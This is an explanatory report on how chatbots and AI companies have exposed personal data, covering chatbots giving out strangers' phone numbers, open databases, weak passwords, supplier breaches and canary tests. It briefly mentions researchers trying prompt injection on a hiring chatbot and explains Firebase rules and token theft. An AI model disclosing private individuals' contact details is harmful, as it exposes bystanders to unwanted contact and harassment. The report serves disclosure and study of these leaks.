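Newer reports involve ordinary questions to chatbots, so they are closer to what the public would experience. However, most current chatbots can search the web while answering, so outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a phone number came from the model or from a page it had just opened.

In December 2025 Futurism tested Grok, xAI's chatbot, with the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Using prompts as simple as a name followed by "address", it got the correct current home address for ten of them. An analysis by EPIC, a US privacy organization, connects these results to data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal details. Grok more likely found the addresses through live search than through memorization, because brokers' websites publish current addresses and a model's training data is always at least somewhat out of date.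 But Futurism used Grok's free web version, where a correct answer doesn't prove which source it came from.

An out-of-date answer does not prove that a chatbot memorized the information, because it may have found it in an old document that is still online. When a Gizmodo reporter asked ChatGPT for his own phone number, it gave him one he had given up years earlier. The chatbot appeared to have taken the number from an online PDF of a freedom-of-information request he had once made.

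Chatbots have also given out people's phone numbers in place of a business's. In June 2025 Barry Smethurst, a man in the UK, asked Meta's assistant on WhatsApp how to contact a train company and received a private individual's number. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) classifies this as an AI malfunction that breached someone's privacy, but that classification doesn't establish where the number came from. Meta told the *Guardian* that the number was publicly available online and had the same first five digits as the train company's.

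At least three explanations are possible. The model could have memorized the man's number and attached it to the wrong name, the assistant could have misread a web page, or it could have started with the train company's digits and made up the rest. UK phone numbers have 11 digits, so getting the first five right leaves a million possible endings, many of which belong to somebody. In that case the assistant would have disturbed a stranger without leaking any stored information about him.

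Chance is a much less likely explanation when chatbots repeatedly give out the same number. Gizmodo mentions a software developer in Israel who started getting customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. In Spain, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reported in November 2026 that an engineer had received at least eight calls or messages in three months from people trying to reach pharmacies and other businesses. Both Gemini and ChatGPT had given them his number. Two companies' models are very unlikely to invent the same nine digits independently, so they probably relied on a common source, such as a directory with an error. The calls don't show whether the models had trained on that source or found it through search.

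How the engineer can stop the calls depends on how the chatbots got his number. If they found it by searching, correcting the page should eventually stop the calls, but if the models memorized it, the calls could continue even after the page disappeared. In May 2026, the University of Washington's Security and Privacy Research Lab described ongoing work at the university on how people can use chatbots to find personal information about others.

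### Tracing an answer to its source

If a parent asks a chatbot for the football coach's mobile number and gets the right one, a screenshot alone would not show that the model had memorized it.

An investigator can check where the number came from by asking the same version of the model the same question with web search turned off, no attached files, and a fresh account, since some chatbots draw on earlier conversations. If the number still appears, and the product has no hidden reply database like Iruda's, it must have come from the weights or from a guess. If it doesn't appear, the model may still have memorized it, because it may have refused to answer or may produce the number only once in 50 attempts.

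A model can often guess a work email address or a town, so for these the investigator would still need the comparison with people outside the training data. Finding the text in the training data also helps, but few companies publish their data, so outsiders can usually show only that the number was on a public page before the model's training ended.

The working keys from the coding assistants come closest of these cases to passing these checks. The chatbot companies could settle many of the others, because their records can show whether the assistant ran a search before it answered. A person receiving unwanted calls has no access to those records, and the model may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

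Most people whose details a chatbot leaks would never know to ask about it. Someone whose phone number is given out takes no part in the conversation and may not have an account with the company. A user who wanted the number in order to harass the victim has no reason to tell them where it came from. Even a company that wanted to warn the victim would first have to notice that one answer among millions contained a real person's details.

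The journalist found out because a researcher wrote to him, and the Spanish engineer because customers called. Leaked phone numbers and email addresses are unusual because people who receive them tend to use them, which alerts the owner. Tom would get no such call if a chatbot told a stranger about his epilepsy.

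## Case reports of open databases and weak passwords

An open database is much easier to document than a memorized phone number. Whoever finds it can count the records, see what kind of data they hold and note when the company closed off access. Researchers have described five cases from 2025 and 2026 in enough detail to compare them. In two, at DeepSeek and the AI model reseller 302.ai, anyone on the internet could open the data without logging in. The other three companies had a login, but it let in unauthorized people.

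### Storage without a password

Wiz examined DeepSeek's systems in January 2025, just after the company's assistant reached the top of Apple's App Store. In the week Wiz published its findings, DeepSeek also paused new sign-ups because of a cyberattack, according to *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed* (Nolan, 2025).

Wiz's researchers started by listing DeepSeek's internet addresses. They found about 30, most of which led to ordinary things such as the chatbot or its documentation. Websites normally communicate through two numbered channels, called ports 80 and 443. Two of DeepSeek's addresses also had ports 8123 and 9000 open, which led to ClickHouse, a database program that many companies use for logs.

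The researchers found DeepSeek's ClickHouse database within minutes. ClickHouse has a web page where an administrator can type commands, and DeepSeek's copy required no password. The researchers used it to list the database's tables. One table, log_stream, had more than a million entries going back to January 6, 2025, including chats in plain text and secret keys.

A count of a million log entries doesn't show how many conversations or users the leak affected, because one chat can produce many entries and some entries may contain only technical details. A visitor had full control of the database, not just the ability to read it. Depending on the database's settings, a visitor could also have read other files on the same server, though Wiz did not try this.

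The company 302.ai sells access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models through a single service. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that the company had left a storage bucket (roughly a shared folder on a cloud provider's servers) open to the public. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the bucket held 17.6 million files. Images, video and audio took up nearly all the space, and about 144,000 chat logs made up less than 1% of the files.

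Those logs contained the user's prompts, the answers, the time, the model and the cost of each request. Some included a date of birth or home address, which the users had probably typed in themselves. Another 26,000 compressed archives held conversation summaries and files that people had attached. Cybernews could not establish how the storage became public, but thought it was probably an accident.

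Several of the logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a well-known sex doll manufacturer. A customer asking that chatbot about an order would have had little reason to know 302.ai existed. The companies that made the models could not have prevented the leak, because the open storage belonged to 302.ai.

### A database rule that admits every user

Chat & Ask AI is a wrapper app from Codeway, a company founded in Istanbul in 2020. Codeway claims the app has more than 50 million users, who can choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In January 2026 an independent researcher who goes by Harry found that he could read their chats. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, he had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. That averages about 12 messages per person, compared with a thousand per account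 in the OmniGPT breach, so many people had probably only tried the app a few times. The database held each user's complete chat history, with timestamps, settings and the name the user had given the chatbot. Some people had asked it about suicide or for help writing a suicide note.

Codeway had built the app on Firebase, a Google service that supplies apps with a database and a login system. In a more traditional design, the app contacts the company's server, which decides which records to fetch. Firebase lets the app contact the database directly. A few lines of code, known as security rules, then determine what a user can read. Google's *Basic Security Rules* describes these rules as "the only safeguard" against malicious users.

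Suppose Tom uses an app built this way, and the database keeps his chats under his user ID, tom41. The developer could protect them with either of these rules:

```
// Any-user rule
match /users/{userId}/chats/{chat} {
  allow read: if request.auth != null;
}

// Owner rule
match /users/{userId}/chats/{chat} {
  allow read: if request.auth != null
              && request.auth.uid == userId;
}
```

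The "match" line sets which records the rule covers. When someone requests Tom's chats, userId becomes tom41. The variable request.auth contains the login information sent with the request, which is null (empty) if the person has not logged in. The any-user rule checks only that request.auth isn't null. The owner rule also checks that the logged-in person's ID is the same as the ID on the record.

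| Who requests Tom's chats | Any-user rule | Owner rule |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who has not logged in | Refused | Refused |
| Tom | Allowed | Allowed |
| A stranger with an account of their own | Allowed | Refused |

The any-user rule looks secure because the developer is likely to test it only while logged out, when no chats appear, and while logged in as Tom, when only Tom's chats appear. The app never shows anyone else's chats because it requests only those of the person using it. To notice the mistake, someone has to bypass the app, log in under one account and ask the database for another person's records.

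Letting any authenticated user read the chats also provides little security. Authentication only establishes which account a request comes from, and in most consumer apps anyone can open an account in a minute. Firebase even offers anonymous accounts, which pass the same test. The any-user rule does not check whether an account is entitled to a particular record, a separate step that security engineers call authorization.

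Google Cloud's *Fix insecure rules* warns developers about this by labeling a version of the any-user rule that covers an entire database "Not recommended". With that version, a stranger could read, change or delete Tom's chats without even knowing his ID. However, Google also says that the any-user rule can be useful while an app is in development. If the developer forgets to replace the rule before release, the app works just as well for its users. In *Auditing Firebase*, a security tester who writes as moizxsec calls this kind of rule, combined with open registration, the most common mistake they find in apps built on Firebase.

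The published accounts disagree about whether Codeway made exactly this mistake. 404 Media, which saw emails about the discovery, reports that anyone could become an authenticated user and then reach the stored data. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) describes the rules as public, which would mean that visitors didn't need an account. Codeway did not respond to Fox News, and its actual rules have not been published. In either case, an outsider could get in without stealing a password. Malwarebytes adds that the leak also affected users of Codeway's other apps.

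### An administration panel and a guessable record number

Bondu makes a stuffed toy that talks with children using models from OpenAI and Google. In *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, Thacker (2026), a security researcher, writes that a neighbor who had ordered two of the toys asked him whether they were safe. He passed the question to a friend, Joel, who looked for about half an hour before noticing an unfamiliar address, console.bondu.com, in the technical information that Bondu's site sends to browsers.

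The page at that address had a "Login with Google" button. Joel expected a page for parents, but when he logged in with his own account, he reached the company's administration panel. Google had confirmed who he was, but Bondu's panel did not check whether he worked there, which is the same flaw as in the any-user rule.

The panel contained transcripts of every conversation children had had with the toy. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* puts the number of transcripts at over 50,000. The panel also contained children's names, birth dates, likes and dislikes, the names of relatives, and goals their parents had set for them. Bondu had a practical reason to keep this data, since the model received the child's profile and earlier conversations as background for each new one. Audio recordings were better protected because the company automatically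 deleted them after a set period.

Joel and Thacker could also have restarted the toys or changed the software on them. They found another way to get the children's profiles, by guessing a child's ID and requesting the matching profile.

A similar flaw affected many more people at McHire, the site that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use to recruit staff. Applicants there chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai that asks for their contact details and the shifts they can work. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, Carroll and Curry say they became curious in June 2025 after reading complaints that Olivia was giving nonsensical answers.

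The researchers tried prompt injection on Olivia without success. They then noticed a small link for Paradox staff on the restaurant owners' login page and logged in with 123456 as both the username and the password. Wiz could fairly cite this as an example of a basic risk that mattered more than an exotic one. However, the case is a weak test of language models because Olivia seemed to be choosing from a list of preset replies.

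The password alone exposed no real applicants, because it made Carroll and Curry administrators of a test restaurant whose only employees worked for Paradox. They applied for one of the restaurant's fictitious jobs and opened their own application from the employer's side. Their browser fetched the application by number, roughly 64,185,742. When they requested a slightly lower number, the server sent them the contact details of a real person who had applied to McDonald's.

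The server checked that they were logged in, but not that the application belonged to their restaurant. Security researchers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. Each record could include the applicant's name, email address, phone number and home address, along with a token for logging in as the applicant and reading the original chat.

Carroll and Curry write that more than 64 million applicants were at risk. That figure matches the number of records, and there may be fewer applicants than records because one person may apply several times. Paradox replied that the system held chats but not job applications, and that it had exposed no Social Security numbers. A fraudster might not need Social Security numbers, because somebody who has just applied to McDonald's could well believe a text message that offers the job and asks for bank details to set up payroll.

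Paradox called the episode an isolated oversight, but Krebs on Security (2025) found other problems by searching collections of stolen passwords. At the end of June 2025, malware on the device of a Paradox developer in Vietnam stole hundreds of login details. Among them was a seven-digit password that the developer had at one point used for the Paradox accounts of several large customers, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. The malware also stole a browser cookie for Paradox's central login system, set to expire in December. A thief can sometimes use such a cookie to get in without a password or a second security check.

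Paradox said that few of the passwords still worked. The theft of the credentials is confirmed, but nobody has established that the applicants' chats were stolen, and Krebs on Security did not report that anybody had used the credentials to read the chats.

### How long the data was open and who else saw it

All five companies fixed the security flaw once they knew about it, some very quickly. Much less is known about what happened before the fixes.

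| Case | Closed after the report | How long it had been open | Evidence about other visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Promptly, exact time not given | Unknown; log entries began on January 6, 2025 | None reported |
| McHire | Login in under two hours, the rest by the next evening | Unknown; the test account had been idle since 2019 | Paradox said nobody else had used the test account |
| Chat & Ask AI | Within hours | Unknown | None reported |
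| Bondu | Panel ten minutes after the full report, other flaws by the next day | Unknown | Panel's access logs showed only the researchers |
| 302.ai | After Cybernews made contact, exact time not given | Unknown | Cybernews found no sign of malicious access |

The times were short partly because the researchers worked hard to reach someone. Joel's first email to Bondu's support address got no quick result, so he messaged the chief executive on LinkedIn an hour later. Carroll and Curry found no contact for reporting flaws, so they emailed people at random. Other companies have been much slower. TechRadar's *AI chatbot builder leaks hundreds of thousands of records online* reports that WotNot, a startup that makes chatbots for businesses, took more than two months to close a bucket of 346,381 files, including passports and medical records.

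The age of the data does not show how long outsiders could read it. DeepSeek's entries began on January 6, but the database may have become public later, or it may have been public earlier and had its older entries deleted. Vyro AI's server never held more than a few days of logs. Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server* notes that new logs kept arriving, so someone who returned every few days could have collected far more than the researchers found.

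"No evidence of theft" can mean that someone checked complete access records and found nothing, or that there were no records to check. Bondu has the best grounds for the first meaning, because it reviewed the access logs for its administration panel and found no intruders other than Joel and Thacker. But the guessable IDs were a separate way in. Thacker says the company looked for similar flaws in that part of the system, but does not mention a search for anyone who had already used the IDs.

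A larger gap in Paradox's assurance is that it covered only the test account. The company was confident that only the researchers had used that account, and that they had downloaded just five chats containing applicants' information. But Carroll and Curry write that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have exploited the record-number flaw. That would include staff at ordinary franchises, and Paradox did not say that it had checked their accounts.

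According to Communications of the ACM, McDonald's argued that the effect was limited because the researchers had viewed only five records. That number reflects the researchers' restraint, since a thief with the same access could have written a short program to request every record from number 64 million down.

Harry took much more, extracting a million messages from 60,000 Chat & Ask AI users to analyze them. In this case an outsider certainly copied private conversations, although he also reported the flaw and Codeway fixed it. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* dates his warning to January 20, 2026, and notes that it is difficult to find out whether anyone else had copied the data before then.

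An older case involved CloudPets, internet-connected teddy bears that let children and parents exchange voice messages. Their maker left the customer database open. Hunt, a security researcher who investigated the leak, describes three attempts to alert the company, all unanswered. By the time he wrote about it, outsiders had held the data to ransom, and 583,000 of more than 820,000 user records were in circulation.

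### Familiar mistakes and missing evidence

These mistakes have little to do with AI. CloudPets had an open database years before ChatGPT existed, and guessable record numbers and default passwords are older still. Harry found the same Firebase flaw in 103 of 200 iPhone apps he scanned, according to Malwarebytes. But a chatbot leak can expose more sensitive content than the order history a badly configured shopping app might reveal. Chat & Ask AI revealed what people had written when they were thinking about killing themselves.

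Inexperience may have contributed to some of these lapses. DeepSeek was growing very fast, Bondu was a new company with a new product, and several of the others were small firms reselling access to another company's model. Paradox, however, had large corporate customers and had passed two demanding security audits in 2019, yet its annual security tests still missed the account with the password 123456. The company told Krebs on Security that at the time of the audits it did not hold contractors to its internal standards.

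The largest companies can also leave data exposed. In 2023 Wiz discovered that Microsoft's AI researchers had shared some training data through a link that also gave access to 38 terabytes of other material, including passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft said that no customer data was involved. The big American model developers appear only as suppliers in the five chatbot cases. They might protect their databases better, but five cases that became public for other reasons can't establish that.

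Outsiders found all five leaks, and in at least three cases the work took minutes or hours. A moderately skilled thief could presumably have done the same. But published discoveries will contain many exposures and few thefts, however common theft really is. Researchers publish what they find, while thieves have good reason to keep quiet, and a company that discovers its own open database can often close it without telling the public.

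The sizes of the leaks are also hard to compare, and their sum would have no clear meaning, because the headline figures are in different units: log entries for DeepSeek, application records for McHire, messages for Codeway, transcripts for Bondu and files of every kind for 302.ai.

Even so, the exposure was much larger than in the extraction experiments. Nasr and colleagues recovered a little over 10,000 passages from ChatGPT, and the personal details they confirmed had already been on the web. Harry's sample contained a million private messages and was a third of 1% of what he could reach. The Codeway case alone is strong evidence that infrastructure breaches expose more private data than memorization does.

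These case reports are much weaker evidence about harm. None of the published accounts identifies a user who lost money, work or safety because of one of these five leaks. The AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw*, still records harm in the Bondu case because it counts the violation of the children's privacy as harm in itself. Many parents would agree, but on that definition every exposure of private data is harmful, so counting harmful leaks doesn't show how often strangers used the exposed data.

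## Case reports of breaches through suppliers, integrations and software faults

A company that sets every database rule correctly can still lose its users' data, because its suppliers hold copies of the data or keys to it. In 2025 and 2026, thieves obtained such data through a sales chatbot, an analytics service and an inference provider. Companies have confirmed that outsiders obtained data in all three cases, whereas no one has shown this for most of the open databases. The best-known leak from ChatGPT itself, in March 2023, resulted from a fault in shared software rather than from theft.

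### How an access token works

Businesses often connect one online service to another but don't want to hand over a password to do it. For example, a bicycle shop might want the sales chatbot on its website to save each enquiry as a record in Salesforce, a widely used database for sales and support teams, where the shop keeps its customer records.

1. The owner clicks "Connect to Salesforce" in the chatbot's settings, which opens Salesforce's own login page.
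2. The owner logs in there and approves a list of permissions, such as reading and writing customer records.
3. Salesforce gives the chatbot's maker an access token, a long string of characters. It usually adds a refresh token, which the maker can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires.
4. From then on, the maker's servers send the access token with every request.

Most large online services follow this procedure, which engineers call OAuth. A request for the text of the shop's support tickets looks roughly like this:

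```
GET /services/data/v57.0/query?q=SELECT+Description+FROM+Case
Host: bicycle-shop.my.salesforce.com
Authorization: Bearer 7f3a9c51e0...
```

Salesforce checks that the token on the last line is valid and permits the request. Unless the shop has set extra restrictions, Salesforce doesn't check who is sending the request, so a thief with a copy of the token gets the same answer as the chatbot. The thief doesn't have to enter the owner's password or pass the second security check, because the owner already did both in step 2.

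The chatbot's maker needs a separate token for each customer. If it has 700 customers, one break-in at the maker can give a thief access to 700 Salesforce accounts, even if no customer has chosen a weak password or left a database open. The theft would also be hard for customers to notice because the thief's requests resemble the chatbot's normal traffic.

### Salesloft's Drift chatbot

In August 2025, an attacker breached customers of Drift, a chatbot that businesses put on their websites to answer visitors and find likely buyers. Drift's owner, Salesloft, later reported that the attacker had been in its GitHub account between March and June and had downloaded code. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

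*Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens from August 8 until at least August 18 to export support tickets, customer accounts, user details and sales records from Salesforce. Foulger's employer, the security company Darktrace, saw this happen to two of its customers. At one, somebody logged in through Drift from an unfamiliar internet address while the real user was active elsewhere. The intruder looked up which fields a support ticket contains, started a bulk export and then deleted a job, possibly to hide the traces. At the other, the same sequence took less than a minute. Darktrace's software suggested disabling the account, but the customer had set it to wait for a person's approval.

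The attackers then searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems. People paste these into support tickets when they need help with a failed login. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, searched its stolen tickets and found 104 of its access tokens. It had seen no suspicious use of the tokens and replaced them all.

According to Foulger, Google's investigators knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. That figure doesn't measure how many people's records the attackers took. Some of the organizations may not have been breached, since a stolen token did not always work. Okta, which makes login software, reported that the attackers tried a token on its Salesforce account and failed because the account accepted requests only from approved internet addresses.

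Salesforce and Salesloft revoked the Drift tokens on August 20. On August 28, Google announced that the theft went beyond Salesforce, and it advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

Although Drift is a chatbot, the attackers mainly used it to reach customer records. Support tickets are still more like conversations than contact lists, because people describe their problems in their own words.

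### OpenAI's analytics supplier

The theft from Mixpanel three months later was much narrower. Mixpanel measures how people use websites and apps, and has more than 11,000 corporate customers. According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach*, the attack began with a fraudulent text message.

OpenAI used Mixpanel on the website where developers manage their access to its models. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the stolen data may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, the websites people had come from, and user and organization IDs. The data did not include chats, requests to the models, passwords, keys or payment details.

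Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on November 9, 2025, but OpenAI did not receive a copy of the stolen data until November 25. OpenAI told the public the next day and stopped using Mixpanel. At first it said the breach affected users of its API. On December 19 it added that a limited number of ChatGPT users were also affected, because they had submitted help center tickets or logged in to the developer website. It said it had notified them along with everyone else.

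A thief could use this data to write a convincing fake email that greets a developer by name and quotes the correct organization ID, and OpenAI warned its users about such messages. The data did not show what anyone had asked ChatGPT.

The Mixpanel breach did not expose conversations because OpenAI had not sent them to Mixpanel. But many of the chatbot sites that Bekos and colleagues tested did send conversation titles or even whole prompts to tracking companies. If one of those companies stores what it receives, a similar breach would expose people's medical and legal questions.

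### Fireworks AI and the Notion chats

An inference provider has to handle conversations. Fireworks AI, which runs openly available models for more than 10,000 customers, had two security incidents in October 2026. In *Fireworks AI Breach*, David (2026) pieced together the sequence of events from notices by Fireworks and its customers.

On October 6, Fireworks found that an intruder was using its internal credentials. The intruder had read settings that some customers stored with their test jobs, including keys and tokens for other services. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' datasets or to the prompts and answers passing through its systems.

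The second incident started on October 23, when an attacker broke into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The attacker reached those machines the next day and accessed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

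In a fuller account published on November 9, Fireworks said that the intruder in the early October incident had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, datasets and unfinished models. A company's first statement about a breach reflects what it has found so far, and an initial report of "no evidence of access" can be overturned a month later.

One of the customers was Notion, whose software for shared notes and documents includes a chatbot called Notion AI. A Notion feature called Insights showed companies how their staff used the chatbot. To do this, Notion stored transcripts of the chats and had a model at Fireworks classify them.

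According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on November 2 that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to contain only made-up test chats. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks on November 4. On November 6 Fireworks said that the attackers might also have had real customer data. It confirmed the final dataset two days later, and Notion found Insights transcripts in it. Notion wrote to the affected customers on November 9, 16 days after the second intrusion.

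The leak affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, the areas that each team or company shares. For the vast majority of these, the transcripts had no label identifying their author or workspace, and Notion calls these chats "unattributable". The transcripts also left out the results of the chatbot's tool calls, such as searches through other documents.

That protects against someone searching the files for a particular person's name, but only if the name isn't in the chat. Suppose an employee had written, "Help me tell Priya in the Leeds office that I'm pregnant and want to move off night shifts." A colleague could identify the writer without any label. Notion advised affected customers to treat the data as exposed and to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into the chatbot. Notion later reported that keys to third-party services had also been exposed, according to *Notion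 Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026).

The person who wrote a chat may never have heard about the leak. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites users' comments that Notion did not automatically notify individual members and that workspace owners had to do it. An employee who had told the chatbot something private would then depend on their employer to tell them about the leak.

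### A broken promise not to keep data

Fireworks should not have kept the transcripts. According to Notion's help page, which Cornelißen quotes, Fireworks had promised in its contract to retain no data, but Notion learned during its investigation that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used" (endpoints are the addresses to which a customer's software sends requests).

Fireworks' chief executive, Lin Qiao, described the company's retention settings a few days later, as EconoTimes' *Fireworks' Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026) reports. Customers can send prompts one at a time or upload a file with thousands of them as a batch, which Fireworks has to store to process. An account-wide setting for zero data retention blocks such uploads, but it is off by default, and turning it on does not erase existing files. Customers have to delete those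 themselves.

This could explain how Fireworks came to hold the transcripts. Companies use batches for jobs like sorting a large number of old chats, and an attacker could copy a file left over from one. It would also fit Fireworks' statement that its ordinary inference service keeps no data and was not affected. But neither company has confirmed that Notion's transcripts were in batch files, and the explanation doesn't settle who was at fault. Notion says its contract barred retention, whatever the settings were.

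A promise of zero data retention may cover one method of sending data to a provider but not another. Notion users could not check which method Notion had used.

### From Fireworks to Cursor and Uber

Two other companies traced breaches to Fireworks. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, says in *An update on our recent security incident* that an attacker obtained an access key Cursor had issued to Fireworks. The key gave access to a storage bucket containing records of users' sessions with Cursor's coding agents.

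Foma (2026) summarizes the rest of Cursor's notice. The sessions were mostly from 2025 and came from users who had not turned on the privacy setting that prevents training on their sessions. A few sessions contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. These credentials belonged to less than 0.01% of its customers. The attacker used them to get into other online services, then into internal systems, and finally to place a malicious copy of a popular programming extension in Cursor's marketplace. The copy stayed there for about 11 hours on October 29, and at most 5,000 users could have received it.

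In this case, a conversation log was both a target of the attack and a step in it. Coding agents often need passwords and keys, so a full record of a session can contain them. The Drift attackers had searched support tickets because those can also contain passwords and keys.

According to David, an attacker used a supplier's valid credentials to read driver's license data, not conversations, in a cloud storage area Uber had built for that supplier. Uber's alerts did not go off. David notes that none of the public statements confirm that a single intrusion caused the losses at Uber, Cursor and Notion.

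### The ChatGPT caching fault

On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw titles they didn't recognize in their chat history. OpenAI took the service offline and explained the fault four days later.

To avoid searching its main database every time somebody loads a page, OpenAI kept copies of frequently used information in a cache, a faster temporary store. Its servers reached the cache through a pool of shared connections. A server borrowed a connection, sent a question, read the answer and put the connection back for the next request. The software that managed the connections, an open-source library called redis-py, assumed that answers would come back in the order of the questions. This is how it could go wrong for two invented users, Ana and Ben:

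1. Ana opens ChatGPT, and a server asks the cache for her chat titles.
2. The server cancels her request after sending the question but before reading the answer. The connection goes back into the pool with Ana's titles still on their way.
3. Ben opens ChatGPT. A server picks the same connection and asks for his titles.
4. The server reads the first answer waiting on the connection, which is Ana's, and shows her titles to Ben.

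Usually the leftover answer was of the wrong type, such as a payment record where the server expected a list of titles, and the request failed with an error message. Ben saw Ana's data only when the types matched. The mistake was rare until 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, when OpenAI made a server change that greatly increased the number of canceled requests.

A title such as "Epilepsy and driving for work" can reveal most of the sensitive information in a chat. OpenAI said the first message of a new conversation might also have appeared in another user's history if both people were using ChatGPT at around the same time.

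The fault may also have exposed the names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and last four card digits of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI thought that other people had actually seen the details of extremely few subscribers. They could see them only by coincidence, such as by opening the subscription page at the right moment or receiving someone else's confirmation email.

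The engineers fixed the library and added a check that data from the cache belonged to the person requesting it, the kind of check McHire had lacked.

### Italy and South Korea

Ten days after the fault, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority mentioned the leak and also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it in late April 2023 after adding privacy notices, a way to object to training and an age check.

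In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because the company had not notified it of the March 2023 breach. The other reasons were problems with the legal basis for training, poor information for users and the lack of age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled it.

South Korea's regulator dealt more directly with the leak, fining OpenAI 3.6 million won (about $2,800) in July 2023 for not reporting it within 24 hours of learning about it. The fault had affected 687 people in South Korea. The regulator did not find that OpenAI had neglected its duty to protect the data, since the error was in widely used open-source software.

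Neither fine is a good measure of the harm. The Italian fine covered several complaints and is no longer in force, and the South Korean fine was for late reporting. The South Korean regulator had fined Scatter Lab almost 29 times as much over Iruda, mainly for how the company had used people's messages.

### Conversations or customer records

A headline about a breach at an AI company may refer to stolen chats or to a list of email addresses. In the cases above, the split was as follows:

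| Case | Conversations | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT fault | Titles, possibly some first messages | Names, contact details, partial card details |
| Drift | No chatbot logs reported | Support tickets, customer and sales records, keys |
| Mixpanel | None | Names, email addresses, rough locations, ID numbers |
| Fireworks, through Notion | Chat transcripts | Keys to third-party services |
| Fireworks, through Cursor | Coding-agent sessions | Credentials inside the sessions |
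| Fireworks, through Uber | None reported | Driver's license data |

The kind of data that leaked depended largely on the supplier's job. Mixpanel counted visits and didn't need chats, while Notion paid Fireworks to process them. The number of customers is a poor guide to what kind of data leaked. The Notion leak is more relevant to someone worried about a chatbot conversation than the Drift case, which looks like the largest because it involved 700 organizations.

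### What was specific to AI

The Mixpanel theft could have affected any company that measures traffic on its website. Caching faults are also much older than chatbots. On Christmas Day 2015, a caching fault at the online games store Steam showed customers other people's account pages.

The theft of the Drift tokens didn't depend on AI either, as a similar attack in October 2026 illustrates. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes how intruders used credentials from the cloud account of Qubole, a data-processing company, to enter several of its customers' accounts. The customers had set up their systems to trust Qubole's account, so the intruders didn't need a separate token for each customer.

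The attack on Fireworks used ordinary methods too, but the motive was newer. Fireworks linked its October incidents to a wave of attacks in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, counted at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents that month and traced some of the stolen keys to later misuse. Thieves tested two keys within half an hour of the reported theft, and one key was then used to make about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Google's investigators had seen such fraud cost a company more than $100,000 in a day.

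The harm investigators can document in this wave is therefore mostly large bills for businesses. The thieves seem to have wanted the keys and may have had little interest in the chats they also took. That makes misuse of any particular conversation less likely, but the copies can't be recovered, and another criminal could buy them.

AI products also create more copies of conversations for attackers to find. Fireworks had Notion's transcripts because Notion wanted one model to analyze what people had said to another model. Cursor had shared its agent sessions from a collection it was allowed to use for training. Older online services might also send customer messages to a supplier for analysis, but they would have less reason to keep whole conversations for building their next product.

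Stealing private training data can be both easier and more damaging than extracting it by questioning the model. The models that Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned on chats memorized only a small share of the text, and an attacker would still have had to extract it. Whoever copied the training files in Cursor's bucket got the complete text of every session in them. The unfinished models taken from Fireworks also carry some risk, because a thief who can run a stolen model can try to extract its training data without the filters or refusals that a chatbot company adds.

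## Tests of live services with planted secrets and large scans

Several of the leaks described so far were found by luck. A neighbor asked a security researcher about a toy, and ChatGPT users noticed chat titles that weren't theirs. No one can tell from such cases how many similar leaks went unnoticed. Dragos tried to find some unnoticed leaks by sending its own secrets to AI services and waiting to see whether anyone used them. Other researchers have checked many apps for one particular mistake, so they know how many apps did not have it.

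### What the use of a planted secret reveals

Between July and November 2026, a team led by HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, sent nearly two million prompts, each with its own canaries, to widely used AI services. Moore published the results on November 19. According to Cornelißen's *Dragos: Prompts bei KI-Anbietern abgegriffen* (2026), the canaries included web links, hostnames, passwords and keys to AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

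KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) explains that the AWS keys were real and belonged to empty accounts that logged every access attempt. When somebody tried a key, Dragos could look up the prompt that had contained it, along with the model, router and privacy setting.

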